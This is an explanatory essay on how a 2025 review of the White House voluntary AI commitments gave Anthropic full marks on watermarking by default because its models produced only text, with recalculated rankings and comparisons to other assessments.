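# How Anthropic scored on the watermarking commitment in the 2025 review of the White House AI commitments

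## What the White House commitment on marking AI content asked for

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, all four available points on a promise to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images. Anthropic received them by default because it made no models that produce either.

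The watermarking commitment is the fifth of eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration announced on July 21, 2023. It is about helping users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The other seven cover matters such as testing models before release, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on their limits.

### Who signed

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major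 Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

The administration set no penalty for breaking the commitments and, as Wang and colleagues point out, created no mechanism to monitor them. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company could therefore keep the watermarking commitment without giving outsiders any evidence that it had.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, said that companies that broke their commitments might face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency can act against deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one, though this falls far short of an enforcement scheme. James Steyer, who runs the media-ratings group Common Sense Media, welcomed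 the commitments but warned that technology companies had often failed to act on voluntary pledges, Dawn reported in *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023).

### The clauses

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the formal wording of the commitment. Its main clause commits companies to "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio or visual content that their public systems create. The "and/or" lets a company use either method alone. The document does not define "robust".

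A watermark is a signal built into the content itself that software can detect. MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech's watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024) gave the example of Google's SynthID, which slightly changes the pixels of an image. Viewers don't notice the changes, but a program designed to look for the pattern can find it.

Provenance data is a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and what produced it. The most important example here is Content Credentials, which are signed provenance data in the open format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signature lets software check who issued the record. Adobe's image generator Firefly can attach Content Credentials to the pictures it makes.

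A screenshot creates a new file with the same picture but without the provenance data attached to the original. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive, and MIT Technology Review judged such marks harder to tamper with. OpenAI acknowledged in *Supporting EU trustworthy AI ecosystem* that watermarks can also degrade as content moves around online. *Beyond Watermarks*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that bad actors can choose to remove C2PA records. A company could satisfy the wording of the commitment with provenance data alone, even though anyone who wants to pass off a fake can strip that data out in seconds. Whether this is "robust" is debatable, and the White House left companies to decide.

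(Press usage blurs the two terms. The same MIT Technology Review article has OpenAI adding "watermarks to the metadata" of its images. Metadata is information stored alongside the picture, so that is provenance data.)

Companies also promised to develop "tools or APIs" for determining whether a particular piece of content came from their own system. An API lets one program use another. These detection tools read an existing mark rather than adding one, and the type of mark varies by company. According to the evidence Wang and colleagues collected, Amazon offered an API that looks for the watermark of its Titan Image Generator. Adobe's Verify tool reads Content Credentials and checks whether a known source issued them.

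This is much narrower than a promise to build a general detector of AI content. If Amazon's API finds no Titan watermark in a photograph of a politician, the photograph may be genuine, or it may come from another company's model. The clause also doesn't specify who can use the tool, so a company that built one and kept it in-house would have met the commitment as written.

Several qualifications narrow the duty to mark content:

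- It applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermarking system. Companies had no duty to go back and mark the output of image generators already on the market. Since the document sets no deadline, a company that was slow to develop a watermark also postponed the duty to use one.
- The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that created the content. It need not identify the user. A marked picture would thus point to an image generator, and the name of whoever typed the request could stay private.
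- Companies need not mark audiovisual content that is "readily distinguishable from reality", or content designed so that people will readily recognize it as the product of the company's AI. The White House's example is the default voices of AI assistants. Somebody who hears the stock voice of an assistant already knows that a machine is talking. The example extends only to default voices, so an assistant imitating a particular person would presumably not get the exemption.

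The last clause commits companies to work with "industry peers and standards-setting bodies as appropriate" on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated audio or visual content from content that users made themselves. Amazon, for example, sits on the steering committee of C2PA. Unlike the duties to mark and detect content, this pledge does not refer to a company's own systems, so a company with no image generator could still take part.

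### Which models, and for how long

Two general rules limit this commitment. The first concerns how powerful a model has to be for the commitment to apply, and the White House worded it differently in July and September 2023.

In July, commitments that mention particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Claude 2 was therefore excluded, and only a more powerful successor could be covered. The examples include no audio or video generator, although the watermarking commitment covers both types of content.

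The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covered any model more powerful than the same company's most advanced model so far, rather than any model more powerful than the industry frontier.

A company whose best image generator is well behind DALL-E 2 might release an improved one that is still behind. The September wording would cover the new model because it is better than the company's previous best, but the July wording would not. For a company already at the frontier, the two wordings have nearly the same effect, at least for its next big release.

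The word "current" is also vague. If the July baseline stayed fixed at the models of July 2023, most serious models released over the next year or two would have passed it. If the baseline moved with the industry, only a new leading model would have qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine read the rule as covering "the next generation" of models, which doesn't settle the matter. Neither document makes clear whether the September wording replaced the July wording for the first seven companies, though Wang and colleagues say it modified the commitments' scope.

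The watermarking commitment was the same in both versions, but the White House added to the introduction in September. The new text said that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and that managing the risks under each commitment is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". This is the closest either version comes to excusing a company from a commitment that doesn't fit its products. Anthropic had signed in July, before this text was added.

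Under the second rule, which covers expiry, companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The clause gives no date and doesn't specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the overlap was substantial. In September, the White House called the commitments a bridge to government action. Biden issued an executive order on AI that autumn, and his successor's administration later rescinded it, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the commitments.

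### Why many people thought text was included

The watermarking commitment did not cover text, which was the best-known product of generative AI in 2023 and was what Claude produced. If it had, Anthropic would have had something to mark from the start, well before it introduced text watermarks in 2026.

The commitment's formal wording doesn't cover text. The phrase "audio or visual content" occurs six times, counting the heading, and the word "text" never occurs. The introduction to the July document is also limited to "audio and visual content". The exemption for material "readily distinguishable from reality" would make little sense if visual content included words on a screen. A picture or a recording can pass for a real event, but it's hard to see what it would mean for a paragraph of marketing copy to do so.

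Most people never read the formal wording, only the fact sheet that the White House released the same day. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves a copy of the fact sheet, in which the companies commit to mechanisms that ensure "users know when content is AI generated, such as a watermarking system". This version omits the words "audio or visual", which appear in the formal wording, and the September fact sheet repeated the broader version. Biden was just as broad in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where he spoke of "labeling content that has been altered or AI-generated".

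Reporters filled in the gap by including text. Bartz and Hu's Reuters story, *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, said the companies would watermark "all forms of content, from text, images, audios, to videos". The German broadcaster DW also included text in *AI* (2023), a story compiled from Reuters, AFP and Associated Press reports. A few lines later, the story quoted a White House official explaining that the measure "applies to audio and visual content", but it did not point out the conflict.

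The official was right, but the rest of the remark was probably confusing. In the longer quotation that Dawn published, the official also mentioned "a broader regime" for letting consumers know whether content is AI-generated, and called the audio and visual measures "part of a broader system". A listener could easily think that text was already part of that system, or soon would be.

Andrew Ng, who founded the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also read the commitment broadly. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* (2023), he praised the watermarking promise as the one concrete item on a vague list. He expected resistance from businesses that use language models to write marketing content, since they would not want readers to know. That worry only arises if the promise covers text. Ng proposed checking after three or six months which companies had a robust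 watermark, which had a weak one that customers could pay to avoid, and which had none. A company selling only a chatbot would have failed that test unless it had built a text watermark.

Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients that the commitment was about audio or visual content, and OpenAI published the formal wording on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. The broader reading, which included text, still persisted. A later article in the Columbia Journalism Review quoted the fact sheet's language about "content" and then discussed OpenAI's system for watermarking ChatGPT's text, as though the two were related.

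The White House documents give no reason for leaving text out. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the commitment covered video and audio, and MIT Technology Review reported as late as February 2024 that there were no reliable ways to label and detect those when AI-generated either. Politics may have mattered more. Dawn described rising worry ahead of the 2024 presidential election about faked images and recordings, which the commitment does address. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI described work to extend its provenance measures to text, in line with its commitments under a European code. The 2023 wording never required this.

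## How the 2025 review scored Anthropic

The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside by scoring all 16 signatories on what each had published about its own conduct.

Two of the four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, were at Stanford University, and a Stanford fellowship funded Bommasani. Jennifer Wang was at Brown University and Kayla Huang at Harvard. Wang and colleagues published the paper on October 15, 2025, in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. A longer preprint has appendices that explain the individual scores.

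### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The 2025 review split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on a passage in the White House text. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators. The review scored 16 companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in all. A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied, so commitments with more indicators count for more. The watermarking commitment has four, which makes it worth 13.3% of the total.

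Wang and colleagues gave a company a 1 on an indicator if they found public documents from the company showing that it had met the indicator, and a 0 if they found no such documents or the documents didn't show enough. A company that did the work without disclosing it would therefore get a 0. The reviewers acknowledge this, but they think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures when the promises were so public. They didn't use press reports, leaks, outside analysis, or anything published after December 31, 2024.

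The reviewers first collected blog posts, technical reports, company policies and similar material by hand. They then ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and checked the linked pages.

Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole group discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6% rate "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Two people who each answer yes about half the time will agree on about half the questions by chance, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

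The authors said a core source of disagreement was ambiguity in how the commitments apply to each company. They wrote specific criteria for the indicators during scoring, partly in response to such disputes.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the reviewers looked at the company's flagship, the model they judged most capable or best known at the end of 2024. For Anthropic they chose the updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which can read images but produces only text.

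### The four watermarking indicators

The preprint gives a criterion for each of the four indicators:

- **Audio:** the company develops and implements provenance or watermarking systems for audio created by any of its publicly available AI models.
- **Visual content:** the company does the same for visual content.
- **Detection tools:** the company develops tools to verify whether a piece of content came from its own systems.
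- **Work with peers:** the company collaborates with others on a standard technical framework for authenticating content in AI.

The first two criteria are stricter in one respect than the White House text, which asked companies only to "develop" such systems. But they are looser about robustness, because the word "robust" appears in the names of both indicators but not in the criteria themselves. Even provenance data that is easy to remove could therefore earn the point.

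The four criteria don't cover how to score a company that makes no audio or images, so the review dealt with that case in the scores themselves.

### Anthropic's four points

Anthropic scored 1 on all four indicators, which gave it 100% for the commitment. Wang and colleagues justified each score with the same sentence, writing that Anthropic's flagship models do not generate audio or images, so its score defaults to a pass. They cited no source for any of the four scores.

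The authors gave these points by default because they judged that the indicators did not apply to Anthropic. They had found no watermark, detection tool or standards work to credit. This departs from their own definition of a 1, which requires documents from the company. They did cite such documents for other scores in Anthropic's row, including a post in which Anthropic described its internal red-teaming, where a company's staff attack its own model to find weaknesses.

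Anthropic had a web page matching its actions to its voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues praised the page as an example for other companies, but added that it did not show whether Anthropic met their standard on any indicator.

### What other companies got points for

Google also scored 100%, but it earned the audio, visual and detection points by building SynthID. It earned the fourth point by contributing to guidelines on synthetic media from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group.

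OpenAI got full marks for its own systems too. The review's references include a 2024 OpenAI post about tracing the source of images and sound online. Microsoft earned points for a watermark in the speech from its "personal voice" feature, provenance data on content from its AI services, a tool for reading Content Credentials, and co-founding C2PA.

Amazon's score mixes the two approaches. Amazon received the visual point for stating that every image or video from its Nova models carries a watermark, and two more points for its detection API and its seat on the C2PA steering committee. It received the fourth point, for audio, by default. The review's only explanation was that Nova "does not provide audio capabilities", although this default point does have a source.

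The flagship rule doesn't explain all of these scores. OpenAI's flagship (o1), Microsoft's (Phi-4) and Meta's (Llama 3.3) were all text-only, so these companies would also have qualified for default points if only flagships had counted. Their scores instead reflect other products, which fits the criteria's reference to "any" of a company's public models. This makes no difference to Anthropic, which had no audio or image model at the time.

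Some of the evidence was thin. Adobe got its audio point for a web app that lets people attach Content Credentials to their work, including audio files. This helps musicians who want to sign their recordings, but it isn't the same as marking audio that Adobe's AI generated.

Only two companies scored below 100%. Stability AI scored 75%. It got the visual and detection points for building Content Credentials into its API, and the fourth point for working on the C2PA standard with an industry initiative. It got a 0 on audio because of "no relevant evidence." This seems inconsistent with Amazon's score, since Stability AI's flagship image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, doesn't produce audio either. The most likely explanation is that Stability AI also had a separate music generator, but the justification doesn't mention one.

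Wang and colleagues describe Apple as the only company with audio and visual models to score 0%. Apple was the last company to sign and had only about five months before the cut-off.

### How much of the average came from default points

The average score for the watermarking commitment was 92.2%, far above the next highest, 64% for public reporting. Wang and colleagues attributed the high scores to "non-applicability". They wrote that in many cases companies satisfied the indicators "vacuously", because they make no audio or visual models and so had nothing to watermark.

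Fourteen companies scored 100%. Eight of them did so wholly by default: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Together, all 16 companies received 59 of the 64 available points, an average of 92.2%. Those eight account for 32 default points, and Amazon received one more for audio. So 33 of the 59 points, more than half, were not awarded for marking or detecting anything.

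The other eight companies do make audio or image models, and the paper gives their average as 83.9%. In the score table, six of them have 100%, one has 75% and one has 0%, which averages 84.4%. The paper's figure may leave out Amazon's audio point, since 26 points out of 31 is 83.9%. (The preprint gives the same percentage but counts seven companies.) By either figure, these companies did better on this commitment than signatories did on any other.

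The review also gave default points outside the watermarking commitment, but less consistently. In the preprint's appendix, Palantir passes all three indicators on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because, as far as the reviewers knew, it was not a frontier model developer. In the preprint's main score table, Palantir has zeros for the same three indicators. The published paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, which is exactly the difference Palantir's three points would make. Anthropic's watermarking points are the same in the appendix and the score table.

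### What the default points did to Anthropic's total

Anthropic satisfied 24 of the 30 indicators (80.0%), second to OpenAI with 25 (83.3%). Anthropic lost one point on protecting model weights, two on research into societal risks, and all three on addressing society's greatest challenges.

The preprint and the published paper give different total scores for Anthropic. In the preprint's text, Wang and colleagues give Anthropic 83.3%, tied with OpenAI and Microsoft, and Google 80.0%. But the preprint's score table lists Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, and Anthropic's individual scores add up to 24. The preprint's introduction also names OpenAI alone as the top scorer, which doesn't fit a three-way tie. The published text gives Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. The 83.3% looks like a mistake or a leftover from earlier scoring. Anthropic's watermarking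 score is 100% in both versions.

Four of Anthropic's 24 points are the default points on watermarking. There are several ways to recalculate the totals without them, and the ranking depends on the method. The table applies each method to the six highest scorers and treats Amazon's audio point as a default point too.

| Company | As scored | Default points left out | All four indicators left out for everyone | Default points counted as zero |
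|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| Google | 76.7% | 76.7% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 73.3% | 69.2% | 73.3% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

If the indicators that received default points are left out of both the points earned and the points possible, Anthropic has 20 points out of 26, or 76.9%. It stays second, but its lead over Google shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. If all four watermarking indicators are left out for every company, Google loses four points that it earned with evidence, and Anthropic's lead widens to nearly four percentage points.

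Counting the default points as zero is much harsher. Anthropic drops to 20 out of 30 (66.7%), below Google and Microsoft and level with Meta. Anthropic would have received this score if the review had required documents for every point, as its definition of a 1 does.

A smaller change would also have affected Anthropic's place. It finished one point ahead of Google, so losing one default point would have left the two companies tied.

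How the scores are averaged matters less. The preprint also gives an average that weights all eight commitments equally, regardless of how many indicators each has. By that measure, OpenAI gets 85%, Anthropic 77%, Microsoft 74% and Google 72%. Anthropic is still second if the watermarking commitment is excluded for every company, and it still falls behind Microsoft and Google if its default points count as zero.

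Default points made up a larger share of the score for companies with low totals. They were a sixth of Anthropic's points. Inflection and Scale AI each scored 36.7%, or 11 points, and four of those 11 were default points for watermarking.

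## Whether a company with text-only products should get full marks

Anthropic's default points depend on an argument that Wang and colleagues never set out in full. It has three premises:

- The watermarking commitment covers only audio and visual content.
- Anthropic made no such content.
- A company keeps a promise if there is nothing for the promise to apply to.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should accept the full marks. The premises about content hold up fairly well, except for one of the four points. The premise about promises is harder to judge because it depends on what readers want to learn from a score.

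### Whether the commitment covers only audio and visual content

The commitment's main clause is explicitly about audio or visual content, so there is little to dispute about the indicators for audio and visual marking. In the clause on detection tools, companies promised tools to determine whether "a particular piece of content" came from their system, without specifying audio or visual content. Wang and colleagues' criterion for this indicator is just as broad. Taken literally, both would cover an essay that Claude wrote, so Anthropic would have needed a tool to recognize Claude's prose.

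The best reply comes from the clause's context. It begins "They will also", directly after a sentence about marking audio and visual content, and under a heading with the same limit. Most people would therefore take "content" to mean audio and visual content. It would also be odd to exempt text from marking but expect companies to detect it, since the detection tools in question mostly work by finding a mark. The default seems right here.

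The case for giving full marks to a company with text-only products is much weaker for the clause on working with peers and standards bodies, which a company with no image generator could still act on. The review's criterion for this point doesn't mention images or sound, so Anthropic could have passed or failed it based on what it had done.

The review's evidence suggests that companies with text-only flagship models could do this kind of work. When explaining why Nvidia scored zero on a different indicator, Wang and colleagues mention that the company was working with DARPA, a US military research agency, to identify AI-generated images. They also mention that Inflection was involved with the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit whose synthetic media guidelines earned Google its point. Either activity might have counted as evidence, but both companies received the point by default.

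The phrase "as appropriate" in the clause more naturally qualifies how companies work with these bodies than whether they do so at all. It could still reasonably be used to defend the default, since perhaps it was appropriate for Anthropic to leave image standards to companies that would have to use them. But Anthropic also had some stake in these standards because Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read images. A user could upload a photograph and ask whether it was real, and a shared labeling standard would help with that.

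So the fourth point, which was Anthropic's entire lead over Google, should have depended on evidence. Wang and colleagues ran their search for every pair of company and indicator, but they don't report what they found for Anthropic on this one.

A company should be scored against the formal document it signed, even though the White House fact sheet and press reports such as DW's led the public to expect watermarks on text too. It would be unfair to lower its score because of a journalist's paraphrase. But the score still needs careful explanation, because a reader who remembers the 2023 headlines may assume that a company with 100% was watermarking its chatbot's text.

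### What Claude could produce in late 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced only text, but some text can be displayed as a picture. For example, a model can write a drawing in SVG, a format that describes an image as a list of shapes. If a user asks for a bicycle, the model writes the coordinates of two circles and several lines, and a web browser draws them.

Anthropic's app could turn Claude's code into pictures, so a user who asked for one could get it without leaving the company's website. In June 2024 Anthropic introduced Artifacts, a panel beside the conversation that displays diagrams, web pages and SVG drawings made from Claude's code. In October 2024 it added an analysis tool that let Claude write and run code, for example to turn a spreadsheet into a chart.

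The White House commitment covers content created by a company's "publicly available systems", and an app is a system. Wang and colleagues instead based the default on what Anthropic's models generate. Under the White House wording, Anthropic arguably did offer a system that created visual content.

Most drawings made by code, such as bar charts and cartoon bicycles, fall under the exemption for content that is "readily distinguishable from reality." If they did count, nearly every company with a model that can write programs would be making visual content, and the commitment would reach far beyond the faked pictures and recordings that worried people in 2023.

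Web pages are a harder case. Claude could write the code for a convincing fake of a news site, a bank statement or a receipt. A fake web page looks exactly like a real one because both are made of the same code, so the exemption doesn't clearly apply. A screenshot of the page is an image that could mislead people. Still, the misleading part is the words and numbers, and the commitment didn't cover words. Saying that Anthropic had no models that generated audio, photographs or realistic video would be more accurate than saying it made nothing visual. With that correction, the premise is sound enough for the score.

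### Whether a promise with nothing to apply to has been kept

Wang and colleagues write that many companies satisfied the watermarking indicators "vacuously", a term from logic. The statement "every image generator we offer marks its pictures" is vacuously true of any company with no image generators, even one that has nothing to do with AI, because no generator exists to make it false.

At the end of 2024, Anthropic had done nothing to break the commitment, but nobody could tell from its conduct how it would handle an image generator. It was like someone who promises to return every book they borrow from a friend and then never borrows one. It would be unfair to call that person unreliable, but the friend hasn't learned whether they return books.

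The reviewers had three obvious ways to turn this into a score.

Wang and colleagues chose to give **full credit**. This correctly reflects that Anthropic didn't break its word, and it keeps the arithmetic simple because every company's total is out of the same 30 indicators. But Anthropic gets the same 100% as Google, which built and deployed a watermark, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues write that, where the White House had been vague, they gave credit for "constructive steps" toward a commitment. Not making images isn't a step toward helping people recognize AI-generated images, though it may be a good business decision.

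Under the review's definitions, the score is zero when there are no documents to cite. But a reader would take a zero as a failure. Apple received zeros because it had image models and had only announced that it intended to label their output. Anthropic would get the same score, although no one could have used Claude to make a fake photograph. A company could also raise its score by launching an image generator with a watermark, even though a new image generator adds to the problem the commitment was meant to address.

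"Not applicable" is the most informative entry for the commitment itself, because it shows readers that the question didn't arise. But leaving indicators out of a company's total has the same effect as giving the company its average score on everything else. Anthropic earned 20 of the other 26 points, so leaving out the four watermarking indicators would be equivalent to giving it 4 × 20/26, or about 3.1 points. Inflection earned 7 of the other 26, so it would get the equivalent of about 1.1 points. The rule would therefore give Anthropic two more points than Inflection, even though the two companies were in the same position on watermarking. Reviewers would also have to decide which indicators don't apply to which companies, and companies would have a reason to argue for leaving out the ones they were likely to fail.

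That drawback seems tolerable. A table can show "not applicable" for the commitment and state next to each total how many indicators it covers. Full credit is defensible if the reviewers explain it prominently, and Wang and colleagues do explain it in their results. But readers won't see that explanation if someone copies only the line "Anthropic: 100%" into a slide.

Full credit also makes the commitment less useful as an experiment. In *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, Andrew Ng hoped the watermarking promise would test whether the White House's soft approach to regulation worked, but it provided no such test for the eight companies that received all four points by default.

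The reviewers could have kept the full credit and documented it, as they did for Amazon's default point on audio. They used the Claude 3 model card, which describes models that accept images and produce text, as the source for three of Anthropic's other scores. Citing it here too would have let readers check the claim behind the default score, that Anthropic's products were text-only.

### How evenly the review applied its rule

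Wang and colleagues did not always apply their default to companies in the same position, which makes it harder to accept.

The first inconsistency is in which products they looked at. For OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, they looked past the text-only flagships to other products:

- **OpenAI** got its detection point for a tool that estimates how likely it is that DALL-E 3 made an image.
- **Microsoft** got its detection point for a tool that reads the Content Credentials on DALL-E images made through Microsoft's cloud service. The image model was OpenAI's.
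- **Meta** got its audio point for AudioSeal, a watermark for AI-generated speech, and its visual point for visible labels on photorealistic images.

This was the right approach under the review's criteria. But Nvidia received four default points because its flagship, the text model Nemotron-4 340B, generates neither audio nor images. Nvidia also had other products, including its Edify models, which generate images and which Getty Images used for a commercial image generator. If the reviewers had treated Nvidia like Meta, it would have needed evidence for its four points. Without any, its total would have fallen from 50% to 36.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitments may cover models other than the flagships.

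The reviewers were also inconsistent about when an indicator doesn't apply. Inflection got four points for not making audio or images, but in the same table it got a 0 on whether it includes AI systems in its "existing" bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The reviewers explained that Inflection "did not have an existing bug bounty". By the reasoning they used for watermarking, Inflection had nothing to extend and should have passed.

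The clearest example is the commitment on protecting model weights. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, got three points by default because it wasn't a frontier model developer. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and testing to other AI companies, got three zeros because the reviewers found no relevant evidence. Scale AI wasn't known for frontier models either, though the reviewers refer elsewhere to models it built, which might justify treating it differently if the default points didn't depend on a company's models being frontier ones.

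The sums behind the two averages that Wang and colleagues report for this commitment are short. With 16 companies and three indicators, there are 48 points available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Google and Amazon earned one each:

- Without Palantir: 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 points, and 8/48 = 16.7%. The abstract rounds this to 17%.
- With Palantir: 8 + 3 = 11 points, and 11/48 = 22.9%, the figure in the results section.

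The results section is also inconsistent. It gives the average as 22.9%, then states that eleven companies scored 0% and none got full marks. That is true only if Palantir scored 0%. If Palantir's default points count, ten companies scored 0% and Palantir got 100%.

The same three points raise Palantir's total from 36.7% to 46.7%. If Scale AI had received the same treatment, the average for the commitment would have risen again, to 14/48 or 29.2%. Weak protection of model weights is one of the review's main findings, and it holds at any of these figures. But two decisions about companies that mostly don't build frontier models could have moved the average by more than 12 percentage points.

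None of this shows that Anthropic's watermarking points were wrong. On watermarking, the reviewers treated all eight companies whose only scored product was a text-only flagship the same way. But the inconsistencies do show that the reviewers had no general rule for promises that don't apply. They seem to have decided case by case, and a company's score could depend on which case came up.

### How other assessors handled Anthropic

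The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached nearly the opposite result. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including one on watermarking that explicitly covers both text and images. In the Summer 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, Anthropic's watermarking entry is "None found", with no separate entry for images.

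The difference comes mainly from the question. Once text counts, Claude has plenty of output to mark, and there is no need to decide what to do about a company with nothing to mark. (The entry is now out of date. Anthropic has introduced a text watermark, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg discusses in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*.)

The index also defines watermarking more strictly than the White House commitment, which accepted provenance data as an alternative. It lists OpenAI's images as "No watermarking (C2PA metadata)" and notes that people can remove the metadata. OpenAI gets a "No" for text, even though it had developed a watermarking method, because the indicator covers deployed systems, not research prototypes. Google gets a "Yes" for both text and images because of SynthID.

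The Future of Life Institute also gives credit without company-specific evidence, however. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share a "Yes" because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content and the government enforces it. The entry doesn't cite anything the three companies did. The "Yes" is therefore an inference from a legal duty, though a more reasonable one than an inference from a missing product.

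Nobody can work out how much the watermarking entry lowered Anthropic's grade, because a panel of experts gave each company one letter grade for a whole group of indicators, and panelists could weight them as they liked. Watermarking was one of nine indicators in the group on current harms, alongside safety benchmarks, user privacy and military use. Anthropic got a B-, the highest grade any company got in that group. The Future of Life Institute had already included watermarking in the same group in its December 2025 edition, when the group had only seven indicators.

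For the first anniversary of the commitments, Heikkila (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each promise, and reported the answers in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* Six companies replied, including Anthropic, but Inflection did not. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey found more evidence of progress on watermarking and red-teaming than on information sharing and public reporting.

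The survey had no scoring system, so it avoided the problem of default points. A journalist can write that a company makes no images without having to choose between 0 and 1. But the survey relied on companies' brief answers about their own conduct, and it's hard to compare 16 companies in prose. Wang and colleagues wanted numbers for that reason, and once they chose yes-or-no scores, they needed a way to handle promises that didn't fit.

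### Fitting commitments to companies

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments. The White House asked for essentially the same eight promises from companies that train frontier models, companies that sell image software and companies that build applications on other people's models. They are skeptical of this "one-size-fits-all approach" and recommend that governments write commitments either for particular companies or for particular roles in the AI supply chain, and state clearly which companies have each role.

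The reviewers cite asking companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights as an example of a poor fit. Watermarking would have been at least as good an example, since they judged that it didn't apply to half of the signatories. As a better approach, they point to the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because the two companies run different platforms.

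Uniform promises have some advantages. The 2025 review acknowledges that a commitment with no present use for a company may have some later, and a company that signs before it has an image generator is already bound if it launches one. A tailored list would need updating whenever a company's products changed. But a government could get the same benefit by making the duty conditional. It could have required a company like Anthropic to work on shared standards from the start, and to provide marking and detection tools from the day it released a model that generates images or sound. Reviewers could then have scored the standards work on evidence and left the rest unscored until the company released such a model.

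## What Anthropic has done to mark Claude's output

The public record shows no system for marking Claude's output in 2023 or 2024, the period the 2025 review covered. Anthropic published its views on watermarking in those years, and it answered a senator's questions about a related promise on elections.

### What Anthropic said before 2025

Anthropic's earliest statement on marking Claude's output is *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, which dates from when Claude 2 was its newest model. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced only text and that the industry had no standard for labeling text as AI-generated. It thought watermarks might suit some kinds of text, but that marking short passages would be harder than marking images, video or audio, and "possibly intractable". It wanted government, industry, academia and civil society to agree on what a standard should achieve. Its usage policy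 then prohibited impersonating a person by presenting Claude's output as human-generated.

In November 2024, Anthropic launched the voluntary commitments page that Wang and colleagues praised. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the page listed 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Anthropic (2024) wrote only two sentences on watermarking and named no partner, standard or project. It said that Claude had "text-only output" and that, although watermarks were most common on images, the company would continue to "explore and stay abreast of technological developments in this area".

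(The surviving copy has the date November 19, 2024, but it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project that began in February 2025. The wording at the review's cut-off may have been different.)

Anthropic linked those two sentences to a G7 code of conduct and a business pledge from an AI summit in Seoul. The White House commitments appear on the page only as the fourth entry in a list of eight. Readers could learn that Claude produced only text, which supports the default points, but not how Anthropic thought it was meeting the watermarking commitment.

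Anthropic had also signed the AI Elections Accord, which 27 technology companies announced in Munich in February 2024. The accord's first commitment was to develop technology against deceptive election content, such as watermarks, provenance data or classifiers (software that sorts content into categories). In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked all the signatories about their progress. According to its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), only 12 replied, and Anthropic was not one of them.

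Anthropic answered an earlier inquiry from Senator Mark Warner, in May 2024, by describing automated systems that detect misuse of Claude. The Brennan Center (2025) noted that this answer did not mention any tool for identifying where content came from, and rated the technology commitment "partially met".

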